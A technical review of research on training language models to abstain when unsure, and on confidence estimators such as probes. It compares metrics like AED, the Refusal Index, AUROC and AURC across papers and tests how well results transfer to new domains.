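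The other result keeps the answers fixed, so the scores are directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues ranked the ordinary model's answers first by agreement among ten samples and then by R-Tuning-U's stated certainty, which is its probability of "sure". With the 7B model on the new ParaRel domains, agreement gave an AP of 72.13 and stated certainty gave 48.10, while random ranking would give about 42. On the untrained half of MMLU, agreement scored 62.79 and stated certainty scored 42.64, no better than chance. Agreement did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. R-Tuning-U learned to state certainty after its own answers, and it may do better on those. Its much higher AP on its own answers could also come from the answer probability, the other part of its confidence score. Ranking those answers by stated certainty alone would show how much each part contributes, but the paper doesn't include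 that test.

Models trained with R-Tuning refused between 87% and 99% of questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal lives, while the ordinary models refused 35% or less. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so these rates mean little without the refusal rate on similar questions that do have answers. SelfAware, one of the three datasets in this test, contains 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 unanswerable ones, but Zhang and colleagues used only the unanswerable ones.

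The experiment's design limits all of these conclusions. Each dataset has a single split into trained and untrained domains, and a different split could have made the untrained half of MMLU the harder one. With thousands of test questions, the random choice of questions matters little, but variation between domains and between training runs may matter a great deal, and *R-Tuning* reports neither. A more recent paper, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), tests on six out-of-domain datasets and repeats its main comparison with five random seeds. Its out-of-domain AURC ranges from 0.41 to 0.45 across methods, with standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.009. Without similar standard deviations, a lead of one AP point in *R-Tuning* is hard to interpret.

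The accuracy and AP tables also describe different models (R-Tuning-R and R-Tuning, respectively), so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the choice of measure alone. The base models were small and date from 2023. The largest answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly before fine-tuning. Current models answer most of them correctly, so the balance between right and wrong answers, on which AP depends, is now very different.

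Later work gives reasons to doubt that refusal is a single skill. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided the factual errors of LLaMA-3-8B into two kinds. "Associated" errors draw on something the model has learned about the subject, as when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it links with him. "Unassociated" errors are guesses that depend little on the subject. To tell them apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed.

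They then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It refused 29.5% of the questions it had got right, so its refusals were no better than chance at picking out associated errors. Training on associated errors instead worked poorly for both kinds, with refusal rates of 33% for associated errors and 23.5% for unassociated ones.

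The mix of errors varies with how popular the subject is. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, and from their figures, associated errors make up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. A model trained to refuse on obscure subjects could therefore do worse on famous ones, where a larger share of its errors are associated errors, the kind it fails to refuse.

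Studies of unanswerable questions reach different conclusions about transfer. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions about facts that change over time and tested it on other datasets. On SQuAD, correct refusals rose from 193 to 1,062 out of 1,531 unanswerable questions, but refusals of answerable questions also rose, from 19 to 330. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, correct refusals rose from 7 to 33 out of 240, and mistaken ones from 44 to 134. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions reduced a smaller model's refusals of unanswerable SQuAD questions from 1,266 to 11. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalise to new domains. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on material that included questions about Carnatic music, a subject that rarely appears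 in pretraining data. Its results suggest that the abstention policy does transfer beyond the trained domains.

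## Experiments with models that either answer or refuse

A model that only answers or refuses, such as R-Tuning-R, gives one point on the risk-coverage curve instead of the ranking that AP and AUROC need. An experimenter can build a ranking by asking each question many times and using the share of replies that contain an answer as the confidence score. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 samples per question in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* Most experimenters ask each question once, so they need a measure that works with a single point.

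### Accuracy and engagement

Selective accuracy is the usual measure for models that either answer or refuse. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) shows how it misleads, using two imaginary models and a test of 2,500 questions. The first model answers every question and gets 70% right. The second, a fine-tuned version of the first, answers only 10 and gets 70% of those right. Their selective accuracy is the same, but the first model gives 1,750 right answers and the second gives 7.

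Tjandra and colleagues propose the accuracy-engagement distance (AED) instead. Let *I* be the number of wrong answers a model gives and *C* the number of right ones. An ideal model has *I* = 0 and *C* = *N*, the number of test questions. The AED is the straight-line distance from that ideal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{AED}=\sqrt{\frac{I^2+(N-C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

A lower AED is better, although one sentence in the paper describes it as "maximised" when every answer is correct. The first model scores 0.30 and the second scores 0.71, the same as a model that refuses every question.

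A model that answers everything has an AED equal to its error rate, so the AED combines what a model knows with how well it refuses. Refusing one more question lowers the AED only if the model's chance of getting it right is below *I*/(*I* + *N* − *C*), which never exceeds one half. In terms of the penalty-based score, this means the penalty for an abstention is always at least half the penalty for a mistake. That would be too high for a medical system, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than a refusal.

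A worse problem on hard new domains is that refusing at random can improve the AED. This happens whenever the model would get fewer than half of the questions right. A model with 30% base accuracy has an AED of 0.70 if it answers everything and 0.65 if it refuses a random half.

Tjandra and colleagues used the AED to compare ways of choosing which questions a model should learn to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions on which its sampled answers had high semantic entropy, and compared the result with R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ (questions typed into a search engine), BioASQ (biomedicine) and SQuAD with its passages removed. Each model trained on one of these datasets, or on the first three together. The out-of-domain tests used only datasets that the model had not trained on. These are the average AEDs, with either Llama-3-70B or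 the smaller DeBERTa judging whether two sampled answers meant the same:

| Test | Original model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy (Llama) | Semantic entropy (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence answers, in-domain | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 | 0.411 |
| Sentence answers, out-of-domain | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 | 0.432 |
| Short answers, in-domain | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 | 0.427 |
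| Short answers, out-of-domain | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 | 0.482 |

The largest improvement Tjandra and colleagues report, 30.1%, is over R-Tuning-U on in-domain sentence answers. The improvement over the original model on the same test is 4%. The 30.1% is a reduction in AED, although the paper's introduction describes it as a reduction in hallucination rates.

Every method scores worse out-of-domain, but so does the original model, which had no abstention training to transfer. The main reason is that the out-of-domain averages count SQuAD, the hardest dataset, twice. A better test of transfer is the gain over the original model on the same questions. By this measure, with Llama as the judge, semantic entropy's advantage carried over in full, with gains of 0.016 in-domain and 0.019 out-of-domain on sentence answers, and 0.039 and 0.052 on short ones.

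The results for single datasets are less encouraging. On TriviaQA, the easiest dataset, the original model's AED for sentence answers was 0.192. All twelve results from models fine-tuned on other datasets were worse (0.203 to 0.339). On SQuAD, where the original model scored 0.583, most fine-tuned models did better. Models that had only learned to refuse more often would produce the same pattern, because they would lose right answers on easy questions and avoid wrong ones on hard questions.

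For short answers on SQuAD, the original model's AED was 0.702 (lower is better), and fine-tuning on other datasets lowered it by 0.08 on average. If the original model answered everything, refusing a random half of the questions would have lowered it by 0.05. Most of the fine-tuned models improved by more than that, so their refusals were somewhat informative, but much less than the fall in AED suggests.

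### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues wanted a measure that would stay the same when a model became more or less willing to answer. Their Refusal Index estimates the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get that question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

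The model takes the test twice. In the first pass it may refuse. In the second, a new prompt removes that option, and the model must answer the questions it refused before. The experimenter then sorts all the questions into a two-by-two table. For 1,000 questions, it might look like this:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at first | 350 | 150 |
| Answered at first | 150 | 350 |

Pan and colleagues next assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for the model's tendency to get it wrong. The model refuses the question when the first score passes a threshold and gets it wrong when the second passes another. A copula describes how two quantities vary together, separately from how each is distributed. Pan and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, which treats the two scores, after rescaling, as jointly normal with correlation *ρ*.

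The refusal rate and the error rate determine the two thresholds, so *ρ* is the only unknown. Here both rates are 50%, both thresholds are zero, and the share of questions that are both refused and wrong should be

$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

Setting this to 0.35 gives *ρ* = 0.59. Finally, converting *ρ* to Spearman's rank correlation, (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2), gives an index of 0.57.

Suppose this model became more or less cautious while *ρ* and its base accuracy stayed the same. The other measures would change as follows, where the F-score is the harmonic mean of selective accuracy and the share of all questions answered correctly:

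| Refusal rate | Selective accuracy | F-score | AED | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Selective accuracy favours the most cautious version, while the F-score and the AED favour the least cautious. The index is constant by construction, so whether it stays constant for real models has to be tested.

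Pan and colleagues tested this with five models and four prompts that encouraged refusal, from mildly to strongly. The questions came from SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. In the next table, movement is the difference in a measure between the most-refusing and least-refusing runs, divided by the measure's average. The coefficient of variation is the measure's standard deviation over the four prompts, divided by its average. Both are averaged over the five models.

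| Measure | Movement, ignoring sign | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions answered correctly | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Selective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| F-score | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Refusal Index | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Pan and colleagues report that the index changed by 0.07 on average, but they averaged signed changes, so increases in some models cancelled decreases in others. Ignoring sign, the average change was 0.18, still much smaller than for the other measures. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose index changed by 0.42. That model's estimate is doubtful because its reported index of 0.25 lies outside its reported 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

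The index also had the highest correlation, 0.85, with the AUROC that Pan and colleagues computed from 100 samples per question. Two passes take far less compute than 100, although the index needs about 25% more questions than selective accuracy or the F-score to be equally stable.

The index did worst on another kind of stability. Pan and colleagues ranked models in eight settings (the four SimpleQA prompts and four other tests) and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when they are identical. The F-score reached 0.90, selective accuracy 0.69 and the index 0.47, the lowest of the six measures compared. The paper gives 0.25 as the value for random rankings, but the expected value for eight settings is 0.125, and 0.25 applies to four.

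Pan and colleagues argue that the F-score's rankings are stable because some models know more than others on every test. To check this, they used regression to remove whatever accuracy and refusal rate could explain. The index then scored 0.49 and the F-score 0.39. The index led only after they had removed both; when they removed accuracy alone, selective accuracy scored 0.63 and the index 0.50.

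The separate results show why the index's rankings agreed so poorly. Of the five models tested with supplied passages, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest index when the passages supported a false statement (0.70) and the lowest when they contradicted one another (0.17). Mistral-Large had the lowest index in the first case (0.38) and the highest in the second (0.34). The contradictory set had no right answers to score against, so Pan and colleagues mixed it with an equal number of ordinary questions, which makes the two tests harder to compare. Still, a model's index on one kind of question poorly predicted its index on the other.

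### How much the index depends on the copula

To check the Gaussian assumption, Pan and colleagues fitted three other copulas to the same two-by-two tables. The Gaussian copula had the best average log-likelihood, −1,832, compared with −2,087 for the Gumbel copula and −2,200 for the Clayton copula. But this comparison can't show which copula describes the hidden scores. Once the refusal rate and the error rate are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, and a copula with one adjustable parameter can match any value of that number within its range exactly. A worse fit therefore means that the observed number was outside the copula's range or that the fitting procedure missed it.

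The choice of copula can change the index a great deal for a model that refuses most questions. Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 right, then gets another 50 right when forced to answer the other 900. The Gaussian copula gives an index of 0.72. The Clayton copula, which links the two scores most closely among the easiest questions, fits the same counts exactly but gives about 0.45. The two models with the highest index on SimpleQA, Claude-3.5-Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, refused 93% and 85% of the questions.

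The experiment with four prompts is better evidence for the Gaussian assumption, because each prompt gives a different table for the same model and a single value of *ρ* has to fit all four. A single value roughly fit for four of the five models. However, the test assumes that the prompts changed only the model's willingness to answer.

Even if the copula were right, the index could still be too low, because Pan and colleagues define it in terms of probabilities but the table records only one refusal or answer for each question. For example, a model might have a 0.4 probability of refusing and a 0.4 probability of being wrong on each question in one half of a test, with both probabilities at 0.6 in the other half. The true rank correlation between the two probabilities is 1. If the refusals and errors on each question are independent draws, 26% of the questions will be both refused and wrong,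 which gives an index of only 0.06. Real probabilities are probably closer to 0 or 1 for most questions, so the gap should usually be smaller. But a model whose replies vary more between runs could get a lower index even if it judged which questions are hard equally well.

### Comparison at equal coverage

An experimenter can avoid the copula by comparing a refusing model with another model's most confident answers at the same coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* makes this comparison with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA (factual questions about subjects of varying popularity).

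They compared three ways of training a model to abstain. One was R-Tuning. The second, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and usually 0 for a refusal. The third, UCPO, is similar but adjusts the value of a refusal during training. These are the average error rates on answered questions, in percent, over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

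| Method that sets the coverage | Its own error rate | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL (refusal reward 0) | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 26.04 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 22.55 |

At equal coverage, the original model with semantic entropy made fewer errors than R-Tuning in all nine combinations. Part of the gap may be because the original models wrote out their reasoning before answering, whereas R-Tuning's training examples contained only an answer and a statement of certainty. The R-Tuning paper reported high selective accuracy, but it compared R-Tuning with an ordinary model that had to answer every question, so its results don't show that R-Tuning would beat a simple confidence threshold.

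TruthRL did beat the original model. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate at coverage *c* into parts:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*<sub>ans</sub> is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub> is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong.

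With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions with an error rate of 16.21%. At the same coverage, the original model with semantic entropy had an error rate of 22.11%, which is 5.90 points higher. Better answers lowered TruthRL's error rate by 6.13 points, and slightly worse refusals raised it by 0.23. Averaged over all nine combinations, *G*<sub>dis</sub> was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy. Nearly all of TruthRL's advantage therefore came from answering more questions correctly.

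This split is a little unfair to TruthRL because it scores refusals against the original model's errors. If training made the model worse on a question and it then refused to answer, the refusal counts as a mistake. *G*<sub>dis</sub> might therefore understate how well TruthRL detects its own errors.

The last column of the table comes from a model that Zhang and colleagues trained only to answer correctly, using a separate probe to determine when to abstain. This combination had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for refusing. Its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points. TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models.

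AUROC and AURC also gave conflicting results after accuracy training. The training raised base accuracy in every case, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but often lowered the AUROC of the confidence scores, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. AURC still improved in 28 of 36 cases, including many where AUROC fell. The probe deteriorated less than the other scores, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

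Retraining TruthRL with different rewards didn't produce a useful curve. In eight of the nine combinations, raising the refusal reward from −0.5 to +0.5 changed coverage by less than five points. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered almost everything at a refusal reward of −1, and coverage dropped suddenly at −0.9. Adding a confidence threshold to TruthRL's answers can only lower its coverage, because the model gives no answer to the questions it refuses.

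All of these tests are in-domain. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. The probe also learned from that dataset's questions, so its advantage might not hold in other domains.

### Refusing questions about new game features

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, a subject chosen so that some answers would be unavailable to them. Models can look up passages from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version contains the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 concern pages created later, such as one on copper horse armour. An ideal model would attempt all 700 and admit that it lacks the information to answer the other 300.

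Thakur and colleagues tested two Trust-Align models and the 3-billion-parameter model from *Abstain-R1*, all fine-tuned to abstain. Each correctly refused more of the unanswerable questions than the model it was built from, but attempted fewer of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B raised correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3% of unanswerable questions, but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones. They compared these results with a frontier, defined as the highest rate of correct refusals that any of 40 other configurations reached at or above a given attempt rate. They conclude that fine-tuning moves models along this frontier rather than beyond it.

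The frontier connects different models, so it doesn't show what one model could achieve by changing a threshold. It is also a weak standard at low attempt rates, because only one of the 40 configurations, Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted fewer than 92% of the answerable questions. It attempted 78.7% of them and refused 87.7% of the unanswerable ones. Trust-Align 3B's correct refusal rate was 1.6 points higher than Gemini's, but its attempt rate was 35 points lower.

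It is also unclear whether the base model was on the frontier before training. With 35.7% correct refusals, it would have been on the frontier only if it attempted more than 99.4% of the answerable questions. A rough calculation can separate how readily a model refuses from how well it tells answerable questions from unanswerable ones, if its tendency to refuse follows a bell curve for each kind of question and the two curves are equally wide. On that assumption, if the base model attempted more than about 93% of the answerable questions, as 38 of the 40 other configurations did, Trust-Align 3B was worse than its base model at telling the two kinds apart.

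Retrieval had a very different effect from fine-tuning. When Thakur and colleagues gave models five wiki passages instead of none, average correct refusals rose from 17.1% to 56.4% and average attempts on answerable questions rose from 90.6% to 97.3%, so the trade-off between the two rates is not fixed.

These figures depend on what counts as a refusal. Thakur and colleagues did not count a reply as admitting ignorance if it denied that a feature existed, as when some models claimed that copper horse armour doesn't exist. With five passages, such denials made up 13.8% of replies to the unanswerable questions. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next gave more denials than admissions of ignorance, so counting denials as refusals would raise their scores much more than those of other models.

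### Whether abstention training transfers

*Abstain-R1* reports that a small model can learn to abstain on unanswerable questions well enough to compete with much larger models. The survey by Wen and colleagues cites Feng and colleagues (2024) for the finding that abstention training generalises poorly to new domains. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the experimenters measured different things.

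*Abstain-R1* tests its model partly on the kinds of material it was trained on. The main test, Abstain-Test, draws on the same groups of tasks as the first stage of training, and on the test split of a mathematics dataset whose training split supplied the second stage. Two other tests, Abstain-QA and SelfAware, are separate datasets. For SelfAware, the paper reports only the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. For Abstain-QA, it also reports mistaken refusals, so those results are better evidence of transfer.

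Tjandra and colleagues report that Feng and colleagues, among others, score models by accuracy on answered questions. That measure ignores refusals of unanswerable questions, but SelfAware tests for them. The same model could therefore transfer well by one measure and badly by the other.

Two of the experiments already described fit this explanation. On DeclineCraft, a researcher who counted only correct refusals would conclude that all three models' training had transferred to Minecraft, while one who counted attempts on answerable questions would conclude that it had done harm. The description of Abstain-R1's training data doesn't mention Minecraft. Thakur and colleagues also changed the prompt template for Abstain-R1, which may account for part of the difference. Similarly, the fine-tuning by Zhou and colleagues increased both correct and mistaken refusals on SQuAD.

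The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the differences in results, because the training also had different aims. Abstain-R1 was trained to refuse questions with missing conditions or false premises. On an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 for refusing and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. On an answerable one, it earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". A model trained this way should guess when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable question, whereas R-Tuning and TruthRL train models to refuse. Abstain-R1 could therefore become very good at spotting defective questions in new domains without learning to recognize what it doesn't know.

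An experimenter could separate these explanations by training one model on a single domain and testing it on another that contains both defective questions and sound ones that the model can't answer. Forcing the model to answer the sound questions it refused would give the table needed for the Refusal Index. Comparing its answers with the original model's most confident answers at the same coverage would show whether the training had improved on a simple confidence threshold.

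## Experiments with confidence estimators moved to new domains

Because a confidence estimator can score answers that a model has already written, an experimenter can freeze the model, collect its answers once and try several estimators on them. Every estimator then ranks the same right and wrong answers, so the objection to comparing the AUROC of different models does not apply. Any difference in AP, AUROC or AURC comes from how the estimators order the answers.

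Different estimators may score best on different measures, because the measures weight mistakes near the top of the ranking differently. AP and AURC also shift with base accuracy when the test questions change, so an experimenter can safely use AP to compare two estimators on one test set, but not one estimator across two test sets.

### A calibrator for a reading-comprehension model

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on the SQuAD dataset and froze it. They then trained a random forest, which they call a "calibrator", to predict whether BERT's answers were right. They tested all 20 ordered pairs of five other datasets, using the first in each pair for extra calibrator training examples and the second for new test questions. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from the second dataset.

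With BERT's own probabilities as the confidence score, the system could answer 48.2% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD raised this coverage to 53.7%, and one also trained on another dataset raised it to 56.1%. At 90% accuracy, coverage was 21.1%, 26.7% and 29.4%, respectively. BERT answered about 60% of the questions in the average mixture correctly, so even a perfect ranking could cover only 75% of them at 80% accuracy.

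Kamath and colleagues also added the extra examples to BERT's own training data and used its raw probabilities as the confidence scores. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 51.8%. This comparison is less direct, because retraining changed BERT's answers as well as its confidence and raised the coverage of a perfect ranking to 76.8%.

The paper's appendix reports the two halves of the mixture separately. The coverage figures in the next table are estimates from the appendix's averages, at the threshold that gives 80% accuracy overall.

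| Confidence score | SQuAD questions answered | Accuracy on them | New-domain questions answered | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's probability | 59% | 92.5% | 37% | 58.0% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 76% | 89.1% | 36% | 59.6% |

Nearly all of the calibrator's gain came from answering more SQuAD questions. On the new domain, the system answered about as many questions as before and was right only slightly more often. When its accuracy on the mixture was 80%, it was still wrong on two out of five of its answers to new-domain questions.

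Kamath and colleagues also varied the proportions of the mixture. The calibrator barely improved on BERT's probabilities when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from a new dataset. It helped most when the test combined the two. Within each kind of data, BERT's probabilities ranked answers about as well as the calibrator did, but the same probability corresponded to different accuracy in each. At a probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on new datasets.

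### Why a mixture can fail when each domain passes

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers ten questions from each domain, and its confidence depends only on the domain and on whether the answer is right:

| Domain | Right answers | Their score | Wrong answers | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 8 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Out-of-domain | 4 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.95 |

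Every right answer outranks every wrong one from the same domain, so AUROC and AP are both 1 in each domain. Pooling the domains gives 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, or 96 pairs. The eight right answers from the trained domain score below the six wrong ones from the new domain, which puts 48 pairs in the wrong order and reduces AUROC to 0.5. AP falls to 0.72, not far above the chance level of 0.65 for a list this short. If the system must be at least 80% accurate, it can return only four right answers with a single threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each domain would let it return all 12 and no wrong ones.

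Subtracting 0.2 from every out-of-domain score would raise the pooled AUROC to 1 without changing the order within either domain. Pooled AUROC therefore depends partly on calibration, specifically on whether scores mean the same thing across domains.

Pooling can also make a poor estimator look useful. If every in-domain answer scored 0.9 and every out-of-domain answer scored 0.5, AUROC would be 0.5 within each domain but 0.71 on the pooled list, because the model is right more often in-domain. Some of the benefit of Kamath and colleagues' calibrator may have come from recognising the dataset in this way. Without passage length, which differs greatly between the datasets, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. But passage length is also related to difficulty, since a longer passage contains more candidate answers. A detector trained only to tell SQuAD questions from others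 reached just 37.9% coverage, so recognising the dataset was not enough on its own.

The labels limit how precisely any of these figures can measure confidence. Kamath and colleagues read 100 answers that were marked wrong despite high confidence from a calibrator trained with news questions and tested on trivia. In 62 of them, BERT's answer was a valid alternative or differed from the reference only in where it began or ended, so the high confidence was justified.

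### Trained probes on unfamiliar datasets

Most later estimators use a language model's hidden states. In an early version, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor of whether a model knows the answer to a question and called its output P(IK), for "I know". Researchers have since built many probes, and they disagree about how well these work on new data.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They kept the test set the same and changed the training data, which avoids the usual difficulty with base accuracy. If a probe's score on TriviaQA falls, for example, only the change in training data can explain it. The training data come from the same dataset as the test data, from a range of other datasets, or from other datasets that are progressively less similar to the test data.

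Their measure is PRR, where 0 is chance. They compute it from graded marks and from the average quality of the accepted answers, so it doesn't convert exactly into AUROC. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers:

| Confidence score | Same dataset | Range of other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
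|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Hidden-state probe, top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention-based probe, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Hybrid of a probe and sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe and the attention-based probe both score 0.63 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but these scores did not predict how differently they would perform across tasks. After training on one dataset from a different task, the middle-layer probe scores 0.32 and the attention-based probe scores −0.36. The negative score means that the attention-based probe tends to be more confident in worse answers.

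Sequence probability, the probability the model gave to its whole answer, needs no training, so its score is the same in every column. In-domain, the best trained probes beat it by 0.06. Out-of-domain, only the hybrid in the second column beats it, by 0.02. With Gemma-2-9B, the best trained method beats it by 0.02 in-domain, and none beats it in any out-of-domain setting. For short answers, a trained probe may therefore do slightly better than sequence probability on familiar data but much worse on new data.

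On long answers (summaries and long medical answers), sequence probability is at or below chance, scoring −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma, while the middle-layer probe reaches 0.32 in-domain. The probe's advantage nearly disappears on new data, where no method exceeds 0.12. Several probes still score slightly higher than sequence probability there, so Stacey and colleagues' statement that no probe beats it out-of-domain, apart from the one hybrid result, is true only for short answers.

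The method Stacey and colleagues use to mark answers also affects how well a probe seems to transfer. In most tests they use AlignScore, a program that estimates whether an answer agrees with the reference. When a language model judges the same answers instead, the same middle-layer probe keeps 66% of its in-domain PRR after training on one dataset from a different task, compared with 51% under AlignScore.

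Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with AUROC in *From Signals to Transfer*. They compared 19 sets of features across five models and seven question-answering datasets. Probes that read raw hidden states or attention patterns did best in-domain, often with only 128 to 256 labelled examples. On new datasets their lead narrowed considerably, especially when the type of question also changed. Simpler summaries, such as the highest output probabilities, kept more of their performance. More complex probes didn't help, and neural networks with extra layers generally transferred worse than linear probes.

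Experiments on other kinds of output show the same gap. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained linear probes to detect function calls with a wrong argument value, such as a wrong date or amount. When the probes were trained and tested on Glaive, a large dataset, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.98 for five models. When they were trained on Glaive and tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or the reverse, AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, built a probe from the way a model's hidden state changes from layer to layer. It had a better AURC than the highest output probability in 41 of 45 in-domain comparisons. In preliminary tests that left one dataset out of training, it did better in only some comparisons.

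These probes fail on new datasets because the relation between hidden states and correctness changes, not because the information is gone. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked well on each dataset when trained and tested on it. Eusebi and colleagues give an example of the change from Qwen2.5-14B. On a summarisation dataset, unusually large updates in the last quarter of the network predicted mistakes, while on a reading-comprehension dataset the strongest sign of a mistake was a sideways drift near the middle. A probe fitted to the late updates would use the wrong layers for the second dataset.

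A smaller shift may reduce performance less. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook wording and tested them on several other styles, including patients' own words and clinical notes. AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77. As a check, the experimenters shuffled the right and wrong labels before training, which reduced the average AUROC over all layers to 0.488. But for the best layer of each probe, shuffled labels still gave averages of 0.54 to 0.58. Therefore, when researchers report the layer that did best on the new data, chance is somewhat above 0.5, and a transfer result of 0.55 may be no better than chance.

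### Claims that linear probes transfer well

Other researchers report that linear probes generalise robustly. Part of the disagreement comes from what they compare the probes with. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a linear probe on TriviaQA to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. It compared the probe mainly with a classifier that used a general-purpose embedding of the question's text and had no access to the model. The classifier had a slightly higher AUROC on TriviaQA, but the probe did better on every other dataset except GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

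This is good evidence that hidden states contain something that transfers better than the wording of the question. It doesn't establish whether the probe would beat the model's own answer probability on those datasets, and probes usually failed to beat that baseline in Stacey and colleagues' tests on short answers. But a probe that reads only the question has a practical advantage, because the system can abstain before it starts computing an answer.

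Researchers may also mean something other than ranking when they say that a probe transfers. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes on language models that judge other models' answers, and measured calibration. Their main statistic, the Kuiper metric, adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy from the lowest score to the highest and takes the widest spread of the running total. Lower is better. These are the results for Llama 70B:

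| Test data | Probe | Judge's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (in-domain) | 0.017 | 0.135 |
| JudgeBench (out-of-domain) | 0.062 | 0.152 |
| RewardBench (out-of-domain) | 0.065 | 0.035 |

On JudgeBench, the probe had the best Kuiper score for all eight judges. On RewardBench, stated confidence scored better than the probe for seven of the eight. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. The judges are right more often on RewardBench, so their usually excessive confidence is closer to their accuracy there, while the probe, trained on harder data, is underconfident. The change in base accuracy again determines which estimator does better, this time by affecting calibration. None of these figures measures how well an estimator ranks right verdicts above wrong ones.

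The third source of disagreement is the size of the shift. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier papers on probe robustness and found no two that used the same set of out-of-domain datasets. More than half tested only one kind of shift, and 46% left out a strong untrained baseline. In the papers that reported favourable results, the new data were often fairly close to the training data.

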